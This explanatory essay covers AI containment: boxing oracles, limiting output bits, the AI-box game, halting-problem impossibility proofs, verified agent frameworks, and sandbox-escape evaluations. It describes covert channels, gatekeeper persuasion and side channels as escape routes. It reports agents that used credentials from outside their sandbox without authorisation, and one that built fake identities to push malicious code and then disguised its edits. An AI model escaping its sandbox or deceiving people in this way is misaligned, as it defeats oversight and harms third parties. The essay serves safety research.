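The most basic method is physical confinement. The oracle sits in a shielded cage inside a concrete bunker, with no moving parts under its control and perhaps with explosives around it. This stops it from building anything itself, but a person outside could still build something on its advice, such as a useful machine with a hidden flaw. People might also come to depend on the oracle so heavily that nobody dares to turn it off.

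Resetting the oracle after each run prevents some long-term plans from developing. But the people asking the questions remember earlier answers, and if they paste one into a new question, they restore part of the oracle's memory. Restricting what the oracle learns is probably less useful, because every question reveals something about the people asking, and they can't tell how much a superintelligence would infer.

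Checking a random sample of an oracle's answers is more promising. The checkers have to choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it cannot behave well only on the questions it expects them to check. Suppose they verify 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find no errors. If the true error rate were 0.3%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so they can be fairly confident the rate is lower. However, an error rate just under 0.3% still allows nearly 3,000 bad answers in a million, and a hostile oracle would save them for the questions that mattered most. The method also works only for questions that people could eventually solve themselves.

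Another check is to put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. A lie succeeds only if they all tell it, which is unlikely if they differ enough and do not know one another's aims. Two copies of one model would be a poor choice, since they might well arrive at the same lie independently. The companion paper also discusses leaving bait, such as extra computing power in a forbidden place, to see whether the oracle takes it. According to the paper, this should help in early development but would be nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap.

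### Removing the reason to manipulate

An oracle trained to make accurate predictions may have an incentive to manipulate its readers, because one way to be right is to make the prediction come true. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a design intended to remove this incentive. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down without receiving a reward before people read its answer.

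The reward is *R = I × S(F, o)*, where *F* is the quantity the oracle has to predict, *o* is its answer and *S* is a score for accuracy, such as minus the squared error. *I* equals 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. Only hidden answers can earn anything, so an answer that persuades a reader to open the box earns nothing. The oracle does best by giving the average value it expects *F* to take if nobody reads the prediction.

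Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would score better by predicting 10.5, because publishing that figure would raise the profit to 10.5. The network instead learned to predict the profits companies made when its predictions were hidden, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its published predictions stayed wrong because publishing them changed the profits.

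The design suits only some questions. For example, an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone would test the treatment even when the oracle's answer stayed hidden. If people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may take the second's answer into account, which defeats the purpose. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a later design that doesn't need to hide real answers, because the hidden cases occur only in the world model the oracle uses for planning.

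Neither design counts as containment if the test is to substitute the most hostile model possible, because both assume that the system pursues the reward its designers gave it. A model with some other aim could write a manipulative answer whatever the scoring rule, and readers would see the whole answer.

### How much a narrow answer can carry

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle's answers to a fixed list, and software rejects anything else. This limit would hold even for a hostile model, and one can calculate how much information gets through.

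A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and distinguishes two possibilities. Each further answer doubles that number, so *n* answers can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, which is enough to identify one resident of a city of a million people. But 20 bits can store only two and a half characters of text at the usual eight bits per character. Someone who learns 20 bits of a random 128-bit encryption key still has to guess the other 108.

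Small changes to the answer format can greatly increase how much information a contained system can send. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow about a million possible messages (2²⁰). Allowing "undetermined" as a third answer raises that to about 3.5 billion (3²⁰). If each answer is instead a probability given to three digits, it carries about 10 bits, so 20 answers carry about 200 bits, compared with 20 bits for yes-or-no answers.

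The limit also has to cover all the answers that a reader might combine. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine people who are confident that no 5-bit message is dangerous, but who have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half is one of 32 messages believed to be safe, but nobody has examined the 1,024 combinations, so the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying and rewarding each answer before asking for the next, which works only if half an answer can be checked by itself.

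Limiting the number of bits in an answer limits how much information it can convey, but not how much damage it can do. Suppose engineers ask an oracle whether a dam can safely hold another two metres of water, and it wrongly answers yes. That one-bit answer could cause a flood that kills thousands of people. The oracle only had to choose between yes and no, because the engineers supplied the plan and the means of carrying it out. Similarly, a single bit can reveal a whole secret if the secret is small, such as whether one company is about to buy another.

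The calculation also fails if the oracle can vary something that nobody is counting. If it can choose the second within a minute at which each yes-or-no answer appears, every answer has 120 distinguishable forms instead of two, and 20 answers can carry about 138 bits instead of 20. Releasing answers on a fixed schedule closes this channel, and applies Lampson's advice to force a program into an agreed pattern. The oracle could also signal by refusing to answer, crashing or drawing more power, and each of these channels would need a similar fix.

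The software that displays an answer can also be a weak point. *The AGI Containment Problem* lists past flaws in terminal programs, which show text but also obey certain codes embedded in it. Some of these flaws allowed text to run commands on the viewer's computer, so someone could lose control of a machine just by displaying an answer, even if they didn't believe it. A one-bit output, which is a single 0 or 1, is too short to contain such a code.

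### The reader as part of the boundary

If a person can release the AI, containment is only as strong as that person's judgement. Yudkowsky devised his AI-box role-play for people who said that no argument could persuade them to release an AI. One player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, and they talk for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to let the AI out.

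Yudkowsky won three of five games. He won the first two, in March and July 2002, with $10 and $20 at stake, and then one of three games for larger sums. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, by the pseudonymous player Tuxedage, reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI after an earlier loss. By the end of 2013, Tuxedage had three wins and three losses. Among other players' accounts, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a win for the AI, and *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

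These scores can't be turned into a success rate because nobody recorded every game, and players chose whether to take part and whether to write about it. Yudkowsky describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". After his first two games, he decided to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. He made an exception for the three games with larger stakes, whose gatekeepers seemed to him merely curious. Tuxedage thought that gatekeepers should win by default and called exceptions a statistical anomaly.

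The secrecy makes the wins even harder to interpret. Under Yudkowsky's rules, neither player reveals anything but the outcome unless both agree, because people who knew what had happened could say that it wouldn't have convinced them. A commenter on Tuxedage's post adds that such people forget that the AI player might have tried a different tactic on them. Both points are fair, but the secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging whether the winning argument would work outside the game. A critic in the forum discussion *AI in a box* suspects that gatekeepers gave in because a win for the AI would draw attention to the danger of real AI. Such an appeal arguably breaks the rule against real-world considerations, and a win based on it wouldn't be evidence about a real box, but nobody can rule it out without a transcript.

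Even with transcripts, the game would differ from a real box. The gatekeeper decides alone whether to release the AI and may not consult friends. If the AI player claims to have a cure for cancer, that player also decides the test results, whereas a real laboratory could run its own tests and take a week to think. But the AI player is only human, and tricking the gatekeeper into an accidental release doesn't count as a win, though a real system could escape that way.

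Accidental release may be the more pressing problem. In Anthropic's experiment with coding testers, most people approved a plainly dangerous command even though nobody had argued for it. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2017 that no one had studied how an AI might get people to open a container by mistake. They added that the action that releases the AI could be something as harmless-looking as plugging in a device, especially to someone without technical training.

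The role-plays still seem informative because confident people sometimes changed their minds. SoundLogic, who lost to Tuxedage, later disowned the decision to release the AI, but with a real AI that would have been too late.

### Training readers and adding more of them

Babcock and colleagues expect that very few people would need to deal directly with a highly capable system under test, so a laboratory could screen and train them carefully. This is an advantage over ordinary corporate security, which has to protect thousands of employees from fraudulent emails. But those few would face the most skilful manipulation, under great stress, and one of them might deliberately release the system for ideological reasons. A developer could not screen and train the millions of people who use a commercial assistant in the same way.

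Requiring several people to agree before an AI is released should help, if they don't all fall for the same argument. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one reader. If three readers judge independently and all must consent, the chance of release falls to 0.1%. If any argument that persuades one reader persuades them all, it stays at 10%. If each reader can release the AI alone, having three independent readers raises the chance to about 27%. Yudkowsky suggested testing both kinds of committee, including one whose members are each able to release the AI but are allowed to do so only together.

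A laboratory could make the judgements more independent by having one person talk to the system and another, unknown to the system, read only the transcript. The system would then know less about whom it had to persuade. The reader could also wait a day before deciding, which would deprive the system of the momentum that Tuxedage recommends to anyone playing the AI.

Dry formats remove much of the opportunity for persuasion, because it is hard to flatter or frighten someone with a number. *The AGI Containment Problem* adds that outputs are safer when the system optimised them for a known purpose other than persuasion, and that publishing them is much riskier than showing them to developers. An image classifier's labels would be safe for almost anyone to read, but a superintelligence's essay might not be. Babcock and colleagues also suggest adding noise to outputs such as images to destroy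 hidden messages. Noise would do little against an argument in plain words, because the argument survives as long as the text is readable.

### From one bit to working code

The safest formats are also the least useful for most work. The table shows how quickly an output's capacity grows, counting 8 bits per character of text.

| Output | Most it can carry | What it is good for | How people can check it |
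|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 bit | Accepting or rejecting an idea that people already have | Study the same question separately |
| A choice from 1,024 options | 10 bits | Picking a candidate from a list | Test the candidate |
| A page of 3,000 characters | 24,000 bits | Explanation and advice | Read it and verify each claim |
| A program of 1,000 lines, 40 characters each | 320,000 bits | Doing a task directly | Review it, test it and run it in a sandbox |

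Narrow answers can still be valuable when a solution is hard to find but easy to test. A correct 10-bit answer could identify the right compound among 1,024 candidates and save a chemist years of work. Armstrong and O'Rourke extend this to less clear-cut questions, such as which research project to fund. The funder backs the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. In both cases people have to draw up the list, so the oracle can't propose anything they haven't thought of.

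Strict output limits suit mathematics unusually well, because a simple program can check a proof without understanding it. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) argues for oracles that handle only one domain, such as mathematical computation. A proof may run to millions of characters, which leaves plenty of room for hidden messages, but a laboratory could keep the proof inside the box and release only whether the checker accepted it. People would then learn from a single bit whether the theorem holds, but not why, which is often what mathematicians most want to know. They would have good reason to trust that bit as long as the checker had no flaw the system could exploit.

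Most useful work has no such checker. Someone who asks for business advice wants reasons, and reasons can persuade. Babcock and colleagues expected competition to rule out severe limits on output, because anyone who adopted them would fall behind. As they expected, today's coding agents routinely produce whole programs, which are far too large for limiting the number of bits to give meaningful protection.

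Scepticism also protects less against code than against advice, because a program does the same thing whether or not the person running it trusts it. Tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include, so they could miss a flaw that the model placed deliberately. A company can run the program in a second sandbox first, but a repair to an online shop eventually has to go live, and it then has the site's access to customers and their payments.

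## Whether containment can be guaranteed

A company about to run a model's code would like stronger assurance than tests provide, but Alfonseca and colleagues proved that nobody can build a checker that correctly determines, for every program, whether running it will do harm. They posted a first version of the argument in 2016, and by 2021 they had concluded from it that superintelligence cannot be contained. The proof is correct and only a few lines long, but it supports a narrower conclusion.

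### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts to ten stops, while one that keeps adding 1 until it reaches the largest number never does. The halting problem is to find a single method that always determines correctly, in finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input. Running the program and waiting doesn't solve it, because a program still running after a year might stop tomorrow. Even tiny programs can run for a long time before stopping. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a machine with only five internal states, discovered in 1989, that takes 47,176,870 steps to halt.

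In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no general method can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. If a program called Halts could always give the right answer, a programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes a program's code as its input. Contrary runs Halts to check whether that program would stop if given its own code, then does the opposite. It runs forever if Halts returns yes and stops if Halts returns no. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of whatever Halts predicted, so Halts cannot always be right.

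### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues start from a best case in which someone has already specified perfectly what counts as harm. Their checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), takes a program *R* and its input *D*, and answers whether running *R* on *D* would harm people. A second program, Control, blocks *R* if the answer is yes and runs it if the answer is no. To show that Harm cannot exist, they construct a program that it could not handle:

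```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run program T on input I
    HarmHumans()
```

The argument then takes five steps.

1. *T* can be any program and *I* any input. Running *T* by itself hurts nobody.
2. HarmHumans is an action that harms people and takes a finite time. The computer reaches that line only if *T* stops.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
4. If Harm could check HaltHarm correctly, its answer would reveal whether *T* halts.
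5. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so there is no such checker.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program a computer can run and take at least one harmful action. Both assumptions are plausible, but they also hold for an ordinary laptop that can switch off a hospital ventilator, so the theorem has little to do with intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use phones even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, because systems that learn are harder to predict. That may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

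### Does the checker have to be right every time?

The theorem applies even to one fixed program if its possible inputs are unlimited, because HaltHarm is a single program that receives *T* and *I* as its input. A laboratory usually wants to check only one system, but narrowing the check in this way does not by itself avoid the theorem.

The theorem allows for a checker that is right in many cases. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) explains that any algorithm for the halting problem must fail on infinitely many cases but may answer others correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, but never zero.

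How reassuring a small error rate is depends on who chooses the cases. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) shows that for any finite set of tests, one can write a program that passes them all and misbehaves on the next input. He grants that such a program is unlikely to arise by accident. A hostile system might produce one on purpose, but it would have to know or guess the tests.

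Another reply is that real computers have limited memory, whereas the halting problem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. In principle, then, running it for long enough always shows whether it halts. But even one kilobyte of memory (8,192 bits) allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, so this test could take hopelessly long. Cleverer methods often work, but nobody can rely on them in the worst case.

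### Refusing what cannot be verified

The theorem also applies only to checkers that must answer yes or no for every program. A more cautious checker could run only the programs it can prove harmless and refuse the rest. In proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program must attach a proof that it is safe. Finding the proof may be hard, but checking it is quick and requires no trust in the supplier, which could be the AI itself.

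This kind of checker can avoid ever approving a harmful program, but only by rejecting some harmless ones. Gumbau Mezquita describes this as a trilemma, in which a checker of sufficiently powerful systems cannot at once avoid all false approvals, approve everything that is safe, and run fast enough to use. Security engineers usually give up approving everything that is safe. An allow-list, for example, blocks a harmless website that nobody thought to include.

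Under the definition that Alfonseca and colleagues use, containment must prevent every harmful run without preventing any harmless ones. By that standard, a superintelligence on an unplugged computer isn't contained, since unplugging it also prevents harmless runs. Their result rules out perfect containment that never blocks useful work. This still matters because a company selling an agent would want both the containment and the useful work.

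### Restricting the programs

Some kinds of program are much easier to check. If a programming language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, every program in it halts, so there is no need to check whether a particular one does. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI systems in a similar way. Each system would combine operations from a finite set already proved aligned, and would have to reach a final state within a finite number of steps.

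A guarantee that a system will stop is of little use without the proofs about its operations, because the system can do harm before it stops. For example, coding agents' runtimes often set a maximum number of steps, so the agent's own loop will end, but an agent can delete a database in one step.

Alfonseca and colleagues object that formal verification, or mathematically proving that software meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence used against epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language and information about the whole world. They are probably right that nobody could verify all of such a system, but their objection doesn't apply to the software around it, which can be much simpler.

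Gumbau Mezquita's objection concerns systems that rewrite themselves. He accepts that one can, in principle, check a fixed, finite system. But a system that changes itself could turn into any of infinitely many finite systems, and a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no method can confirm every true safety claim covering all of them. He also proves that no algorithm can always determine from the current version whether the next one will be safe. One remedy is to stop the system after each change and check the new version before it runs. This takes time, and a company whose competitors don't wait might be tempted to skip the check.

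### A boundary does not have to predict

The most important reply for containment is that one can prevent an action without knowing whether a program will attempt it. Suppose HarmHumans is a command, sent over the internet, to open a dam's floodgates, and HaltHarm runs on a computer with no network connection. It is still impossible in general to determine whether *T* will halt. If it does, the computer tries to send the command, but the command cannot reach the dam, so the gates stay shut.

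The proof itself relies on the same idea, that isolation makes a computation harmless. In its first step, Alfonseca and colleagues reason that running *T* hurts nobody because "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". (A Turing machine is the idealised computer used in such proofs.) The difficulty arises only because they then add a harmful action outside the isolation.

An engineer can inspect a computer to find out whether it has a network connection, but no general method can determine whether a program will ever try to use one. Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar distinction for code. Rice's theorem, which generalised the halting result in 1953, shows that no general method can decide whether a program has a given property of what it computes, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the program's description, such as whether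 it has at most 100 states.

Disconnecting the computer prevents only harm through the network. Someone may still read its screen and act on what it displays, and most agents need a connection to do their work. If an engineer restores the connection and adds a filter, any guarantee depends on the filter's rule. A rule that compares an address with a list is quick to apply and always gives an answer. But a rule that lets through every harmless message and blocks every harmful one would again need the impossible checker. Gumbau Mezquita counts boxing among the methods that avoid the impossibility results by giving something up, in this case much of the system's ability to affect the world.

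Some other impossibility arguments don't concern boundaries. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) gives the example of an AI given the order "Disobey!" The AI can't obey this order without disobeying it, so no AI can follow every order. This is a problem for anyone who defines control as complete obedience, but containment doesn't depend on the AI following orders.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit founded by researchers from cryptography and other fields, treats an impossibility result as a possible sign that a problem needs reformulating. For containment, the obvious reformulation is to ask whether the software around a system will ever allow an action outside a specified set, rather than whether the system will do harm.

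### What a proof about a boundary covers

Moon and Varshney proved a guarantee of this kind for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The version they verified offers the model four kinds of action. The model can read files only inside a chosen folder, call only the tools on an allow-list, and take only a limited number of steps. The proof covers any sequence of these actions that any model could choose, yet the halting problem doesn't arise, because each rule is a simple comparison that always finishes.

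In their proof, Moon and Varshney compare an abstract specification of safe behaviour with a more detailed description of how the framework operates. They show that the two start in matching states and that, whatever action the model chooses, each step in the detailed description matches a step in the specification and is safe if that step is safe. By induction, every step is safe however long the agent runs. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to verify each path through the framework.

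This guarantee applies only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world goes through the checked interface. If the agent can also open files directly or exploit a bug in the operating system, the proof does not cover those actions. The interface must also be narrow. Moon and Varshney warn that if it includes a general command line, the framework can restrict the agent to using that tool but cannot control what the agent does with it. Coding agents routinely need a command line, so most of their protection has to come from the sandbox underneath.

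Engineers have verified some of that lower layer too. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with proofs of correct function and security, and CertiKOS, which extends this kind of proof to kernels that handle several activities at once. Most agents run on Linux, macOS or Windows, whose kernels have no comparable proof. Moon and Varshney mention a recently disclosed Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let a program gain unauthorized privileges.

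Even a verified kernel is only proved correct against a mathematical model of the machine. The proof for seL4 excludes hardware faults, and Moon and Varshney's model leaves out timing, side channels (unintended signals such as power use) and the behaviour of the hardware. A proof about file permissions would not rule out a program signalling through radio interference from the computer's memory, because the model does not include radio waves. Nor does a proof establish that an administrator chose the right settings, and a verified kernel will enforce a mistaken permission. In the Cowork leak, for example, the data left through an address that Anthropic had deliberately approved.

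The specification can also be wrong, and a proof checker may not catch the error. Moon and Varshney used language models to write their specifications from a template of things to monitor. They tried this on a second agent, whose sensitive actions did not match anything in the template. When the language models were given the agent's code, they left the relevant entry blank. The safety rule then required every item on an empty list to be acceptable, which is automatically true. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three of Moon and Varshney's quality checks, although it left the agent's sensitive actions unmonitored.

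Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI models become more capable. This is true of the proof, which already covers every action the interface permits. It is less clear for a deployed system, because a more capable model would be better at finding ways to break the proof's assumptions, such as exploiting a kernel bug or a careless setting. With a proof, however, engineers know which assumptions they still have to defend, and there are far fewer of these than things a model might do.

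### RAND's hypothesis

Some of those assumptions might rest on facts that no amount of intelligence can change. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* summarises their report for RAND, an American research organisation. They hypothesise that reliable safeguards against a superintelligent agent are feasible, because even such an agent is subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They aim to make an attack take enough time and resources that people have a good chance of detecting it and responding, but they don't promise perfect containment.

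The method comes from security engineering. Designers start with building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics, set rules for combining them, and adopt working practices that keep the result usable. They also write a threat model, which specifies exactly what the attacker can do. Without one, a claim that something is secure against a superintelligence is too vague to test.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. At first AIvan can find stored encryption keys, and by the end it can invent new physics. As its assumed abilities grow, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a string of random bits that they share in advance.

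Ordinary encryption relies on the key being hard to find. An attacker trying a billion billion keys per second would take more than five trillion years, on average, to find a 128-bit key. But a clever attacker might discover a shortcut, and nobody has proved that none exists. A one-time pad doesn't have this weakness. The pad is a secret string of random bits, and the sender flips each bit of the message wherever the pad has a 1. If an AI intercepts a 1, either the message bit was 1 and the pad bit 0, or the message bit was 0 and the pad bit 1. Both pad bits were equally likely, so the AI knows no more about the message bit than before. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the intercepted bits contain no information about the message's content.

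This limit holds against any mind, but only if Alice and Bob keep the pad secret and never use it twice, which mathematics cannot guarantee. AIvan could still read the message on Bob's screen, cut the connection or persuade one of them to reveal the pad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and recommend requiring several people to authorise sensitive actions.

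The scenario also concerns only secrecy, with the AI outside trying to get in. Containment must limit actions too, often those of an agent that already has access. No law of physics blocks an agent's bad changes to a live database while allowing its good ones.

Carlsmith argues that restricting what an AI can do is difficult in general because an advanced system might use strategies that humans could not have generated, which a threat model written by humans may leave out. The mathematics of the one-time pad avoids this problem by ruling out every way of extracting the message from the intercepted bits, including ways nobody has imagined. But the problem is serious for everything around the pad, such as the shielding, the storage of the keys and the people involved. Human attackers have already defeated some protections of this kind. For example, the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached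 computers without an internet connection at an Iranian nuclear facility.

In the scenario, Alice and Bob know each time AIvan's abilities increase and can add a layer of defence before the next attempt. Real defenders might learn about a new ability only when an AI used it against them, and replacing the security of a power grid or a data centre takes years.

Other work at RAND is more cautious. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* concludes that containing such an incident requires advances in technical AI safety. *Planning and Preparedness* still treats it as an open question which practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system. Vermeer and Heitzenrater say the next task is to make their hypothesis precise and test it. Until someone does, the case for it rests mainly on well-understood limits in mathematics and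 physics, and on the hope that engineers can build whole systems that depend almost entirely on those limits.

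## Whether agents stay inside imperfect boundaries

Few agents run behind a boundary that anyone has proved secure. A developer therefore has to ask whether an agent could get out, and whether it would try to if something outside would help with its task. In 2026, security researchers found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine was insufficient to contain an agent with strong hacking skills, and Schneier (2026) endorsed this finding in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*. This makes the second question more pressing, because when a sandbox has a gap, containment depends heavily on whether the agent tries to use it.

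### The Siren evaluation

Anthropic built an evaluation called Siren to measure whether agents stay inside imperfect boundaries. Claude gets a routine task in a sandbox that Anthropic has deliberately weakened, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that real sandboxes are sometimes insecure in ways that are hard to anticipate. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before deploying them.

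*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes an evaluation with 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The sandboxes include Docker and gVisor containers and virtual machines. The bait is a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task description may add pressure, such as urgency or a demand to search for something, but it never includes a request to leave the sandbox or permission to use anything outside it. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the weak one, so an agent that gets out can't affect real systems. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

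Suppose an agent has to restart a failed backup but lacks the password for the storage server. A configuration mistake lets it open a folder outside its sandbox that contains an administrator's password. The agent might only look in the folder, it might use the password, or it might use the password with no reasonable grounds for thinking that anyone had authorised it. Anthropic counts these three behaviours separately, and their rates differ enormously.

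| What the figure counts | Recent models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside, or trying to | 21–32% (Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2) | |
| Using files or credentials from outside | 3.1% (Mythos 5.2), 3.3% (Opus 5.5) | 39% (Mythos 5) |
| Misuse, meaning use without reasonable authorisation | 0.6–1.6% (Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2) | 25.8% (Mythos 5), 12.7% (Mythos 5.1) |

The middle row comes from the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in early November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic published the full Siren results. Pogorelec (2026) covered the release in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The rate at which the model leaves its sandbox is at least 21%, not 3.1%. If both figures come from the same scenarios, Mythos 5.2 went no further in roughly 85% or more of the cases where it reached outside.

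The misuse rate is mostly evidence about alignment, since it measures what a model does once nothing is stopping it. The rate of reaching outside the sandbox is more relevant to someone relying on it, because an agent that only reads a confidential file may still repeat the contents in its next report. But reaching outside isn't always a sign of bad intentions. An agent exploring its surroundings may have no way of telling that somebody meant to close a folder it can open.

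This behaviour also occurs outside Siren. Anthropic reports that an external testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files beyond its environment. The company rated the incident as low severity.

Anthropic hasn't fully established why misuse fell from 25.8% to below 2%. According to 杨, its researchers think training examples and practice environments that teach models to respect limits may have helped, along with other factors they haven't yet identified. Without a clear explanation, it is hard to be confident that the next model will behave as well.

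### Rules, reviews and a way to report

The easiest mitigation Anthropic tested was to tell the agent about the sandbox. Anthropic added a few lines to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, describing the type of sandbox and its access limits. It also instructed the agent to stop and report if it lacked a permission it needed. This reduced the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. For the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

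A fall from 21% to 2% is a reduction of about 90%, so the smaller reductions probably came from older models. The instructions seem to have worked best on models that were already less likely to misuse what they found. The size of the effect suggests that many of the newer models' excursions happened because nobody had told them where the limits were. That is encouraging because developers can easily state limits, though only the ones they know about.

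A second mitigation gave the model a tool for reporting weaknesses in its sandbox. An agent that finds the administrator's password can then report it instead of using it or abandoning the task. The report also lets the operators fix the weakness for every later agent.

The third was auto mode, the automated reviewer that checks an agent's actions before they run. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that it blocked 96–100% of the misuse cases in offline replays, where the reviewer judges recorded behaviour. That is better than the 89% of planted dangerous commands it blocked in Anthropic's experiment with coding testers, but the comparison may overstate its performance. O'Rahilly and Kaviani used Siren to tune auto mode as well as to test it, and a reviewer usually does best on the kind of case its developers tuned it for. A replay also can't show what an agent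 would try next after a refusal.

Although the three mitigations leave the hole in the sandbox open, with all of them in place misuse fell to zero for five models and from 25.8% to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

Rules in the prompt, reports from the model, and a fallible reviewer do not amount to containment. A maximally hostile model would ignore the rules and have no reason to report a weakness it could exploit, so only the reviewer would still be in its way. In Anthropic's terms, these measures reduce the likelihood of a failure but not the blast radius. Anthropic cautions that they cannot replace configuring a sandbox correctly and patching its flaws.

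### Ten runs on the live internet

Siren's internet is simulated, but in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned what agents might do with a real connection. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, across seven models, in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a cyber range, a simulated network built for such tests. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking.

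In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. None occurred in the 44 runs with the other five models. These shares are rough guides at best, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

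That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm to anyone, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

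No agent broke out of its sandbox. The virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent attacked those systems. The setup lacked a boundary between the agents and the rest of the world. AISI had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough. General security monitoring triggered an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

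AISI thinks the agents were trying to complete the task. Nobody had instructed them to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to wrongly believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI sees good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

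AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that a model with alignment training needed that instruction. Siren gives some reason to expect that an explicit rule would have helped. But relying on such a rule would be a mistake, and AISI's own remedies are mostly outside the model. It is adding fine-grained network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. AISI's October follow-up on the causes (AISI, 2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

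### Tempting scenarios and suspicious models

Anthropic warns against reading Siren's percentages as the probability of misuse in ordinary work. Every scenario has a hole in the sandbox and an incentive to go through it, whereas most real tasks probably have neither. AISI's test was also unusual, with a difficult hacking task, an open connection and no filters. Both tests can show that a behaviour is possible and whether one model is more prone to it than another, but not how often it happens in ordinary work.

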